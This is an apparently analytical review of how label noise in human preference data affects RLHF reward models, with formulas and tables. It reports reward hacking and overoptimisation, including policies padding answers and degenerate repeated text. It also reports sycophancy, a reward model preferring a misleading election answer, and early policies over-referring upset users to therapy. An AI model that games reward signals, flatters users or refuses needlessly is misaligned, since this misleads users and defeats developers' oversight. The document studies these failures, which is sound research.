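The models that flagged the errors had trained on the same labels, which can make the error count too low or too high. If a model memorises a wrong label, the margin becomes positive and the label is counted as correct. If many labels share a bias, the models can also flag correct labels that conflict with it, as Yeh and colleagues' committee of reward models could. Using ten models does not solve this problem, because all ten began from the same network and differed only in the order of their training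 data. The study-tips label looks wrong to a human reader, but a reward model that simply gave longer answers higher scores would have flagged it too.

The results for the bottom fifth are weaker evidence of labeling errors than they appear. In a dataset with no mistakes, 73% of people might sincerely prefer one kind of answer and 27% the other. A model trained only on the minority's labels would learn the minority's preference and score below chance on the full population's labels, and reversing the training labels would fix it. Wang and colleagues selected the bottom fifth because its labels contradicted the general pattern, so a model trained on it was likely to contradict the pattern too, whether the labels were errors or sincere disagreement.

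The comparison with GPT-4 provides independent evidence, but mainly about pairs with extreme margins. The 500 pairs with the lowest margins were about 3% of the validation set. Most pairs with negative margins lay closer to zero, where GPT-4's agreement with the labels was closer to 50%. Those pairs probably include many near-ties, for which neither label is wrong, so the comparison does not confirm a 25% error rate.

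GPT-4's own reliability is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report that it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, and that the annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time. These rates are far above the 63% to 77% agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic measured for their own labellers, so the annotators probably judged clearer comparisons than those in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 may also share some biases with reward models, although it was instructed to ignore length.

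Part of the noise appears not to have been random. The ordinary reward model reached a higher peak than the models trained with corrected labels on the original validation labels, but not on the labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fitting noise. But a model cannot predict random errors on pairs it has never seen. If fitting noise in the training labels helped it match noise in the validation labels, the errors in both must have followed a common pattern.

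The best evidence that the flagged labels caused the late decline is that accuracy no longer fell when the researchers reversed the labels on the lowest tenth of pairs. But reversing them also removed the labels that were hardest to fit, which would probably have reduced memorisation even if some of those labels had been sincere minority choices.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one size of model. Pan and colleagues later deliberately flipped labels in another dataset and tested language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Reward models built on larger language models were somewhat more accurate, but at every size the ordinary loss did worse than one designed to ignore suspicious labels. But they trained only a small scoring network on top of each frozen language model, so they did not test whether a larger model memorises more when all of its weights can change.

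Even if these objections are right, HH-RLHF contains some plainly wrong labels, and repeated training on labels that contradict the general pattern lowers a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by a few points. The 25% is the share of labels that contradict what the models learned from the rest.

### What reward models memorise

The gradient argument predicts that a network will memorise the labels it finds hardest to fit. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this directly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and out of it 5 times. For each pair they calculated

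memorisation = probability of the recorded choice when the pair is in training − its probability when the pair is left out

A high value means the model gets the pair right only after training on its label. The experiment used PRISM and a second dataset of conversations. A smaller version with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

The strongest predictor of memorisation was how strongly people preferred the chosen answer. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would learn the obvious cases from general rules and reserve memorisation for close ones. The finding also seems to conflict with the gradient argument, since pairs that the model fits easily soon contribute little to the gradient.

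The model memorised strong preferences more than weak ones, which conflicts with the pull formula less than it seems to. The model was little better at predicting pairs it had not trained on when people's preference was strong, so pairs that were obvious to people were not necessarily easy for the model. In PRISM, the training loss also used people's scores, which could directly explain why the model treated strong preferences differently. But the same pattern appeared in the second dataset, where the loss did not use scores, and the pull formula alone cannot explain it there.

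Other results fit the argument. On new pairs, the reward models favoured longer, more complex answers and answers that complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had a very short chosen answer, sometimes a single word, and refusals needed more memorisation than compliance. The study-tips pair, whose chosen answer is four words long, is a similar exception.

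Many of these exceptions are correct. A one-word answer can be the best reply to a factual question, and a refusal can be the right response to a dangerous one. In training, a correct exception and a labeling mistake look alike because both contradict the general rule and both strongly affect the model's updates. A developer who removes every label that the model fits poorly will therefore lose some of the labels that teach it when a long or compliant answer is inappropriate.

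The results were different for disputes over values. The model tended to have middling accuracy on pairs of opinionated answers about political topics, whether or not it had trained on those pairs. This may be because different people gave similar pairs opposite labels, so the model learned not to strongly favor either answer.

These findings are associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues did not test whether the memorised labels were wrong. The estimates for individual pairs are also imprecise, because only five runs left out each pair. But the findings show that label errors are only one of several things a reward model can memorise.

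### Errors that depend on the pair

The reassuring result for random flips assumed the same error rate for every pair. Real labellers make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, but this is not always harmful. If mistakes become more common only as the gap between two answers narrows, and the error rate stays below one half, the better answer in each pair still receives most of the labels on average. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves that flips of this kind never reverse the average update. The Bradley-Terry formula itself describes errors that depend on the gap.

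Labellers' bias toward the answer on the right is also harmless if the order on the screen is random, because it adds variation without favouring any kind of answer. It becomes harmful if the order is related to quality, which NVIDIA's researchers could not rule out for their dataset.

Label errors are dangerous when their rate depends on something other than the gap in quality between the answers, such as length or how hard a claim is to check. Suppose answer A is 2 points better than a reference answer and answer B is 1 point better. A makes a technical argument that labellers often misjudge, so 30% of the labels comparing it with the reference are flipped, compared with 5% for B. With unlimited labels, the reward model scores A 0.63 above the reference and B 0.89 above it. It therefore ranks B ahead of A, even though both error rates are below one half and both answers still beat the reference.

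An average error rate can also hide pairs on which most labels are wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong on 78% of pairs and 60% are wrong on the difficult 22%, the average is about 17%, the same as in the table above. A network that can recognise the difficult pairs will learn the wrong order for them, and collecting more labels of the same kind will only reinforce the error.

Xu and colleagues simulated errors of this kind. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model but with the same form of loss. They gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as answer length, and reversed every label whose probability was above 80%. They tested how often the trained model preferred the better answer on clean data. The figures below are for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated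 by a language model.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Correction with one error rate (cDPO) | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Correction with one error rate (rDPO) | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Estimated error rate for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, one of the two corrections that assumed a single error rate did worse than chance, and the other did not do much better than chance. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same share of labels flipped, ordinary DPO and these two corrections scored between 64% and 66%, while the pair-specific method scored 79%.

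A single error rate fails because it treats a label that is almost certainly right in the same way as one that is probably wrong. In the ordinary loss, a label's pull is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the recorded choice. The cDPO correction subtracts the same constant from every label's pull. In Xu and colleagues' version, the pull is

pull = (1 − p) × (1 − 2e)p ÷ ((1 − 2e)p + e)

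where e is the estimated error rate for that pair. The pull is zero when e is one half, and it changes direction when e is higher, so the model learns the opposite of the recorded label. It also weakens labels that the model strongly contradicts. For a margin of −5.86 and an error rate of 17%, the pull drops from 0.997 to 0.01.

The simulation favoured this method because length helped determine which labels flipped, and the method used length to estimate the flip rates. In a real dataset, nobody knows which features are relevant. The main results also include no runs with uniform flips at the same rates, so they do not show how much of the damage came from the pattern of flips and how much from the number of wrong labels.

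Estimating a separate error rate for each pair is difficult for a more basic reason, which is that different combinations of preference strength and error rate can produce the same split of labels. If 65% of labels favour A, it could be that A is 0.63 points better and no labels were flipped, that A is 1 point better and 17% were flipped, or that everyone prefers A and 35% were flipped. If the error rate were the same across the dataset, a developer could estimate it from pairs with an obvious answer and apply it to the rest. If it varies, the rate on obvious pairs does not give the rate on difficult ones. With only one label per pair, the developer also doesn't know what share of labels would favour A.

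Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in *CleanRM* that noisy labels alone generally cannot reveal these rates, so their method uses a small set of trusted labels, 5% of the training data in their experiments. They tested it on labels that mark single answers as good or bad, after adding errors whose rate varied from answer to answer. They measured R², the share of the variation in the clean labels that the reward model's predictions explain. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

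| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all answers | Separate rate for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

A single rate helped on all three datasets, but it gave only about 40 to 50% of the improvement on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and 25% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues simulated the errors and had not yet extended the method to comparisons between two answers, so the benefit may differ in size for ordinary preference labels.

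Trusted labels help only if the people who provide them do not share the bias. Without such labels, a method has to rely on inconsistency, for example by flagging a label that conflicts with the labels on similar answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledged in their earlier work on such a method that it may fail when errors are regular enough to resemble real preferences. If labellers nearly always prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the few labels that favour the true answer look like noise.

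## Does label noise cause the instability that developers report?

Wang and colleagues at Fudan found that a reward model became less accurate when it trained repeatedly on contradictory labels. Developers have also reported training runs that diverge, results that change with the random seed, and scores that stop tracking quality. Label noise could contribute to any of these problems, but so could small datasets, repeated data, and answers unlike any in the comparisons. The clearest way to separate these causes is to vary the amount of noise and keep everything else the same.

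### What developers reported

The table lists problems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described between 2019 and 2023, with the causes they gave.

| Source | Problem | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Policies with the same KL penalty ended up at different distances from the starting model | None beyond the random seed |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | A network shared by the reward model and the policy overfitted | Far fewer labels than policy training samples |
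| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Reward models differed between seeds | Data order and initial weights |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Overoptimisation | Limited model capacity; few comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Unstable training at 175 billion parameters | None |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Overfitting within a single pass | Correlated comparisons from the same ranking |
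| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Scores became less reliable as they rose | Too few comparisons between high-scoring answers |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Small policies were unstable in reinforcement learning | Their answers differed from the larger model's answers in the comparisons |
| Meta's work on Llama 2, 2023 | Overfitting after more than one pass | None |
| Meta's work on Llama 2, 2023 | Reward models could lose accuracy as the chat model changed | Answers unlike those in earlier comparisons |

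Label noise does not appear in the last column. Ziegler and colleagues called data quality the limiting factor in their experiments, but they were explaining why their summariser copied sentences, not why their runs differed. Developers seldom tested for causes, so their not mentioning label noise is weak evidence against it, and the details of each problem are more informative.

Noisy labels alone cannot explain why only the larger of OpenAI's reward models were unstable, because the 175-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter models presumably learned from the same comparisons. The smaller models trained well across a wide range of learning rates, which set how far each update moves the network's weights. The larger models could potentially predict held-out labels better, which would be surprising if noise had overwhelmed them. Noise could still affect larger models more if they memorise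 more wrong labels. But Anthropic trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters on labels with lower agreement than OpenAI's, and found that larger models were more robust than smaller ones.

Overfitting has a clearer link to noise. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight comparisons. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, one training pass could update the network on the same answer eight times. Processing each ranking as a unit stopped the overfitting without changing any labels, so repetition must have triggered it. The researchers also found that validation loss quickly got worse over several passes. Anthropic and Meta stopped after one pass for the same reason.

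Training repeatedly on the same preference pairs does more harm when labellers disagree. A single label per pair doesn't show that disagreement, so further passes keep widening the gap between the two answers' scores. This does no harm if people would all choose the same answer. If they would split 73% to 27%, widening the gap beyond 1.0 raises the average loss on new labels, although the same answer still ranks first. Validation loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same. The fall in accuracy at Fudan needs a further explanation, such as the model memorising wrong labels.

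### Differences between seeds

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that policies with the same KL penalty but different seeds sometimes moved very different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β, the weight on the penalty, during training:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Here the error is the fractional difference between the current KL divergence and a target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the divergence is at least 20% above the target, β rises by 2% at each step, which pulls the policy back. This made the KL divergences similar across runs, but the runs still differed. The team left error bars off one chart because it had no estimate of the largest source of variance, randomness across training runs.

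The same project included a test without label noise, in which a program replaced the labellers and always chose the text that a sentiment classifier scored highest. Results still varied across five random seeds. Even when every label is correct, runs can differ in the order of the data, the reward model's initial weights and the texts sampled from the policy.

Stiennon and colleagues chose between seeds using only validation comparisons on which labellers were confident. They wanted labels that would match a researcher's choice 80% of the time. Noisier labels could have made a worse reward model look better, so noise can affect which seed a developer keeps even if it does not cause the differences between seeds.

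Noise may also make the order of the data matter more. Random flips shrink the average update but not the variation from one label to the next, so chance has more influence on the result. In the ten reward models from Fudan, the order of the data affected which answer scored higher mainly when the two answers were nearly identical. This fits the idea but does not prove it. People are also least consistent on near-ties, so the closeness of the answers could cause both the noisy labels and the differences between runs.

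These differences do not always affect average accuracy. When OpenAI's researchers tested how well reward models predicted the choices of new labellers, they trained models on five combinations of labellers, with three seeds each. The average accuracies had margins of error of less than one percentage point. However, two reward models with the same accuracy can still score unfamiliar answers differently, and this matters once a policy is trained to get high scores.

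### Anthropic's split test

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested whether a policy's rising scores reflected better answers or errors in the reward model. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other.

Scores from two reward models are not directly comparable, because adding a constant to every score changes none of a model's predictions. The team therefore subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples from all of that model's scores. It also used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001, so little prevented the policies from moving far from the starting model. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

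The team trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case, the scores from the reward model used in training and the held-out reward model rose together at first and later diverged. In the main example, they stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model's average score was higher. Policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

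The gap between the two scores shows that some of the policy's apparent progress came from errors specific to one reward model. If the policy had kept improving in ways that both halves of the data supported, the scores would have continued to rise together.

Label noise could have caused those errors, because each half of the data contained its own accidental labeling mistakes. But the halves also contained different prompts and answers. Suppose that in one half, longer answers almost always contain more useful detail, while the other half includes padded answers that lost their comparisons. Even if every label is right, a reward model trained on the first half may learn to reward length, and a policy trained against it can raise its score by padding. The reward model trained on the other half would not reward that padding. Different random choices during training could also lead two networks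 to score unfamiliar answers differently.

The test can also miss errors that come from labels. If workers preferred flattering answers throughout the dataset, both reward models would reward flattery and their scores would agree. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive because the two reward models might fail in the same way.

Two additions would help separate the causes. New workers could relabel one half, and the team could train another reward model on the same pairs with the new labels and the same seed. Any divergence between the two models would then come from the labels. The team could also train two reward models on identical labels with different seeds, to measure how much divergence the seed alone causes.

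### Familiar answers and high scores

Anthropic's reward models made reliable predictions about familiar answers despite the noisy labels. Models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. The team checked calibration against labels from the same pool of workers, so even a well-calibrated model may have learned the workers' mistakes.

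Bai and colleagues found that their reward models compared pairs of answers less accurately as the minimum score for both answers rose. They suggested that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the dataset contained few of them, and that their scores were close together. They believed that the lack of high-scoring examples made the reward models less robust.

To address this, the team had workers compare answers from newly trained policies and updated the reward model about once a week. In a controlled experiment, they trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons between answers from an early model. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from the early model, answers that a reward model had selected, and trained policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and workers clearly preferred the policy whose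 reward model had learned from the mixture.

The newer comparisons were harder to predict. A reward model trained on all the data matched 74% of the labels on early answers but only 67% of the labels on answers from trained policies. If the newer labels were also noisier, broader coverage helped despite the noise. However, Bai and colleagues warned that their workers had probably improved during the project, so the newer labels may have contained fewer mistakes. The experiment supports their explanation but does not rule out an effect of label quality.

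Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2 in 2023. It collected comparisons in weekly batches and included answers from the latest chat model, because reward models could quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those in their training data. It also checked its reward model's scores against those of a reward model trained on a wider range of public data. The scores had not diverged, and Meta suggested that the regular updates might be the reason.

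Another of Anthropic's findings is consistent with label noise. The reward model overestimated how strongly workers would prefer the final policies. Much of the overestimate arose because the reward model had scored single replies in conversations written by other models, whereas workers held whole conversations with the policies being tested. Bai and colleagues also suspected that score differences cannot simply be added. If answer A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, then A should lead C by 4 and win 98% of comparisons, but they expected the true lead to be smaller. Random labeling errors would produce this pattern, because they limit how often even the best answer can win.

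### Overoptimisation without noisy labels

Scores can stop tracking quality even without preference labels. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how much of its wording matches a human-written one. They generated several summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, then repeated this with more summaries to choose from. Summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by the reward models, and at a substantially lower quality. Since ROUGE does not learn from preference labels, label noise cannot explain why the summaries it chose stopped improving.

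Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment test is a more extreme example. The simulated labeller always agreed with the sentiment classifier, so the preference labels contained no noise. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the policy continued a passage from a novel with text that included "easily easily easily". The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, and its sentiment score did not measure whether the text made sense.

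Missing comparisons can have a similar effect. Early in Anthropic's project, many policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimised these policies for harmlessness. Workers trying to provoke the model chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from it. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few sophisticated responses to harmful requests, and labelling the same pairs more accurately would not have added any.

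Filling such a gap can introduce new label errors. Anthropic planned to ask workers to choose the best reply, but in early trials some workers found it confusing to provoke the model and also choose its least harmful reply. The confusion often led to mistakes in the data.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) name reward models' inaccurate scoring of unfamiliar answers as a primary source of overoptimisation. They attribute it to noisy and subjective labels, combined with neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts such as rewarding length. The ROUGE and sentiment results show that overoptimisation can occur without noisy preference labels. But noise could still make it worse, for example if contradictory labels about a subtler quality lead a network to rely more on an easy shortcut.

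### Experiments that add noise

Controlled experiments can measure the effect of noise directly. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran such experiments at Google on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers paired at random. The reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels.

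They added noise in three ways: flipping labels at random, drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry formula so that most errors fell on pairs with similar scores, or adding a random amount to each answer's score before comparing the scores. They then trained the smaller model directly on the labels with DPO and used the large reward model to measure how often the trained policy's answers beat those of the starting model. They repeated each experiment with 5 to 10 seeds.

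Below 30% noise, each increase of 10 percentage points lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% noise, the trained policy still won more than half the time, but with 50% noise, when labels carry no information, it did worse than the starting model. The three kinds of noise caused similar damage at equal noise rates.

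The decline becomes so steep partly because randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels shrinks the average update to 1 − 2e times its original size. On close pairs, a developer therefore needs about 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to get an equally clear signal.

| Labels flipped | Average update remaining | Labels needed for the same clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
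| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

A dataset large enough to absorb 20% noise can therefore be far too small at 40%.

Gao and colleagues wrote that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in practice are noisy, which would put some developers close to the steep part of the curve. That range probably overstates the number of wrong labels. For Meta's reward models, they list noise rates of 35.5% and 36.8%, which are 100% minus the models' accuracies of 64.5% and 63.2%. This counts every disagreement between a reward model and a labeller as label noise, though some may be the model's errors.

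Their own settings suggest lower rates. In the experiments that used the Bradley-Terry formula, they divided each score difference by a number called the temperature, and raised it until they reached the noise rate they wanted. A temperature of 1 leaves the formula unchanged. Interpolating between their settings gives a noise rate at that temperature of about 21% for summaries and 29% for dialogue. If the large reward model was well calibrated, people would choose the answer it scored lower at about these rates, which are still in the range where extra noise did limited damage.

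The experiment does not show how noise affects reward model training, because the researchers trained only policies on the corrupted labels. The large reward model also both supplied the clean labels and judged the policies, so the policies could do better by learning its quirks. None of the added noise favoured a particular kind of answer. The random amounts added to scores were meant to represent a reward model's errors, but a real reward model can make the same error on similar answers, for example when it scores all long ones too high.

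In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models on the results, starting from four language models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance was largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, most of the reward models kept about 90% to 95% of their best accuracy.

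These percentages make the damage look smaller than it was, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that kept 92.7% of a best accuracy of 70% would fall to 65%, losing a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did worst, keeping 78.9% of its best accuracy on HH-RLHF. If that best was 70%, the model would have fallen to 55%, little better than chance.

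The chat version of the model kept 92.7% on the same data. Meta had already trained it with RLHF, partly on HH-RLHF, so it may have depended less on the corrupted labels. The seed could also explain part of the difference between the two versions.

HH-RLHF already had noisy labels before Shen and colleagues flipped any. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would bring the share of wrong labels to 40% rather than 55%, because some flips would correct existing errors. Gao and colleagues found that the damage from noise accelerated at that level.

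Shen and colleagues also examined why accuracy held up as well as it did. Flipping more labels moved the predicted probabilities towards 50% but mostly preserved the order of the scores. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086, so noise corrected some of the reward model's overconfidence. This benefit is limited, because a model that gave every pair a probability of 50% could be perfectly calibrated and would still be useless for choosing between answers.

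The predictions shrank towards 50% faster for HH-RLHF than for UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues suggested that HH-RLHF's original labels may have been noisier, but they also found that it contains many more pairs of similar answers. Accurate labels on such pairs would also produce less confident predictions, so this result cannot measure how many labels are wrong.

### Why the results seem to conflict

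Gao and colleagues described policies as highly sensitive to noise, while Shen and colleagues described datasets as extremely robust to it. Much of the conflict arises because they emphasised different amounts of noise. The 30-point losses occurred above 40% noise, and Shen and colleagues reported robustness only up to 30% or 40%. Both groups found a gradual decline at moderate rates.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark ignores the size of the gaps between its scores. Those gaps matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so a benchmark can miss damage that affects the trained policy. A benchmark also uses a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training produces new ones.

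The kind of error also matters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* concerns graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". An error of one level often changes only the strength of the preference, so a dataset can contain many such errors but few reversed choices. Errors that depend on features such as length can be more harmful, because they favour one kind of answer. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, flipping 20% of labels in this way removed about half of a DPO-trained model's advantage over guessing.

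### A verdict for each kind of instability

Label noise plausibly contributes to overfitting, but it is a poor explanation for training that diverges. Reward models overfit when they train on the same answers repeatedly, and contradictory labels make that overfitting more harmful. Training for only one pass through the data, with the comparisons from each ranking kept together, prevents much of it even if the labels remain noisy. No developer linked the divergence of very large reward models to labels, and in the experiments with randomly flipped labels, noise made predictions less confident.

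Reward models trained with different seeds differed even when a program supplied perfectly consistent labels, so these differences do not require label noise. Noise probably increases them by weakening the signal that all the runs share. Researchers could measure the increase by training many reward models at each noise rate and comparing how widely their scores vary on the same new answers.

Noise probably makes overoptimisation worse, because it gives each reward model accidental errors that a policy can exploit. But ROUGE and the sentiment classifier failed without any noisy preference labels, and Anthropic's policies improved when workers compared a wider range of answers. The evidence points more strongly to limited coverage than to label noise as the main cause, although Anthropic's experiments could not fully separate the two.

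## How does noise become a departure from the intended values?

A policy can learn something its developer did not intend even when its reward model trained smoothly. Training the policy for high scores selects answers that the reward model mistakenly overrates. Labellers who share a bias also pass it on to the reward model. And a single score has to combine conflicting preferences, which can favour an answer that most people would reject. More labels reduce the damage from selection, but they rarely remove a shared bias and cannot settle how to combine conflicting preferences.

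### Selection favours lucky errors

Suppose a policy generates 16 answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same mean and standard deviation, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

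Suppose a reward model scores 16 answers, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both drawn from bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that score on average, and the winner's true quality averages 1.25. A perfect reward model would have picked an answer with an average quality of 1.77. The errors average zero over all 16 answers, but the winner's error averages 1.25 because answers with positive errors are more likely to win.

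Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for errors of this kind:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

Random label noise adds to the error variance, and collecting more labels reduces this added variance. If noise caused all the error in the example, four times as many labels would roughly halve its standard deviation, and the winner's true quality would rise from 1.25 to 1.58.

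Independent errors make the search less effective, but they do not make the chosen answers worse. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the highest-scoring one would score about 4.6 and have a true quality of 2.3, which is still better than the one chosen from 16. Quality falls only if the reward model makes large errors on particular kinds of answer. For example, one answer in a hundred might contain a fault, such as an invented citation, that lowers its true quality to −2 but raises its score above every other answer's. A larger search could then lower quality even if the model scored all the other answers perfectly.

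| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one has the fault | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | −2.00 |

This reward model would order about 98% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal its fault. But a long enough search finds the fault almost every time.

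### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project in place of people, and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

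The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The score peaks when d reaches a ÷ 2b. The researchers chose this formula after testing up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a logarithm in place of the second d. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their policies could improve for longer before quality fell.

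The gold model's labels were always consistent, so they contained no noise. The smaller models' errors came from limited data and capacity. Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent errors like those in the best-of-16 example could not explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors it would keep rising along with the smaller model's score. They attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data.

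Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, but every model improved with more data beyond that point. Repeating the same labels four times did not improve the gold score, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially. The researchers calculate that splitting training into several rounds, each with fresh labels, raises the final gold score but does not recover the loss that independent errors cause in selection.

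The returns diminish quickly, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, derives a ceiling on how far a policy can improve:

improvement ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random answers is only slightly better than the best of half as many. If every answer were relevant, increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the part of the ceiling that depends on the data from 4.7 to 5.2 standard deviations. The ceiling is the same for exact and noisy labels, although noise makes it harder to approach.

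The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are unrelated, so a label gives no information about answers outside its pair. Real reward models do generalise to similar answers, but the best gold score also grew slowly in the paper's experiments with real networks, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and expanded the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted the results almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

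More labels can therefore partly fix the selection problem, especially labels on the kinds of answer the policy is starting to produce. Anthropic's split test, in which two reward models trained on different comparisons came to score the same policy differently, can detect some of the damage. Neither helps if the labels themselves reward the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues noted that their experiment could not capture this problem because it treated the gold model's preferences as correct by definition.

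### When labellers share a bias

The summarising policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 copied whole sentences, and they suspected that labellers were checking for copied text as a shortcut. In a comparison that supports this, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the text to a human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. They also narrowly preferred those three sentences to the trained policy's summaries on both datasets.

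Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the policy's summaries from each source and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. This explains why the policy learned to copy, but not why labellers preferred three opening sentences to a human-written summary. Some of the human summaries may have been poor. Ziegler and colleagues warned against using the same labellers to train and evaluate a policy, since a high win rate then shows only that the policy has learned what those labellers choose.

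In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with dead links, although Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful". The reward model trained on their preferences did well on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, choosing the better answer 86% of the time. But on three items it confidently preferred a polished, thorough and misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance.

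In the worst case, a user asked how the US presidential election works. The reward model strongly preferred an answer claiming that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes to one that apologized and suggested searching on Google. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes. Labellers who rarely check facts would teach a reward model to make this choice, but the example does not prove that this happened. Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading answer, and the reward model had trained only on answers from language models, so it may have failed because the answer was unfamiliar.

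### Do labellers reward flattery?

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the shared bias that researchers have studied most. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the preference label from these differences.

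The features correctly predicted 71.3% of new labels, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors when the other features were held equal. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

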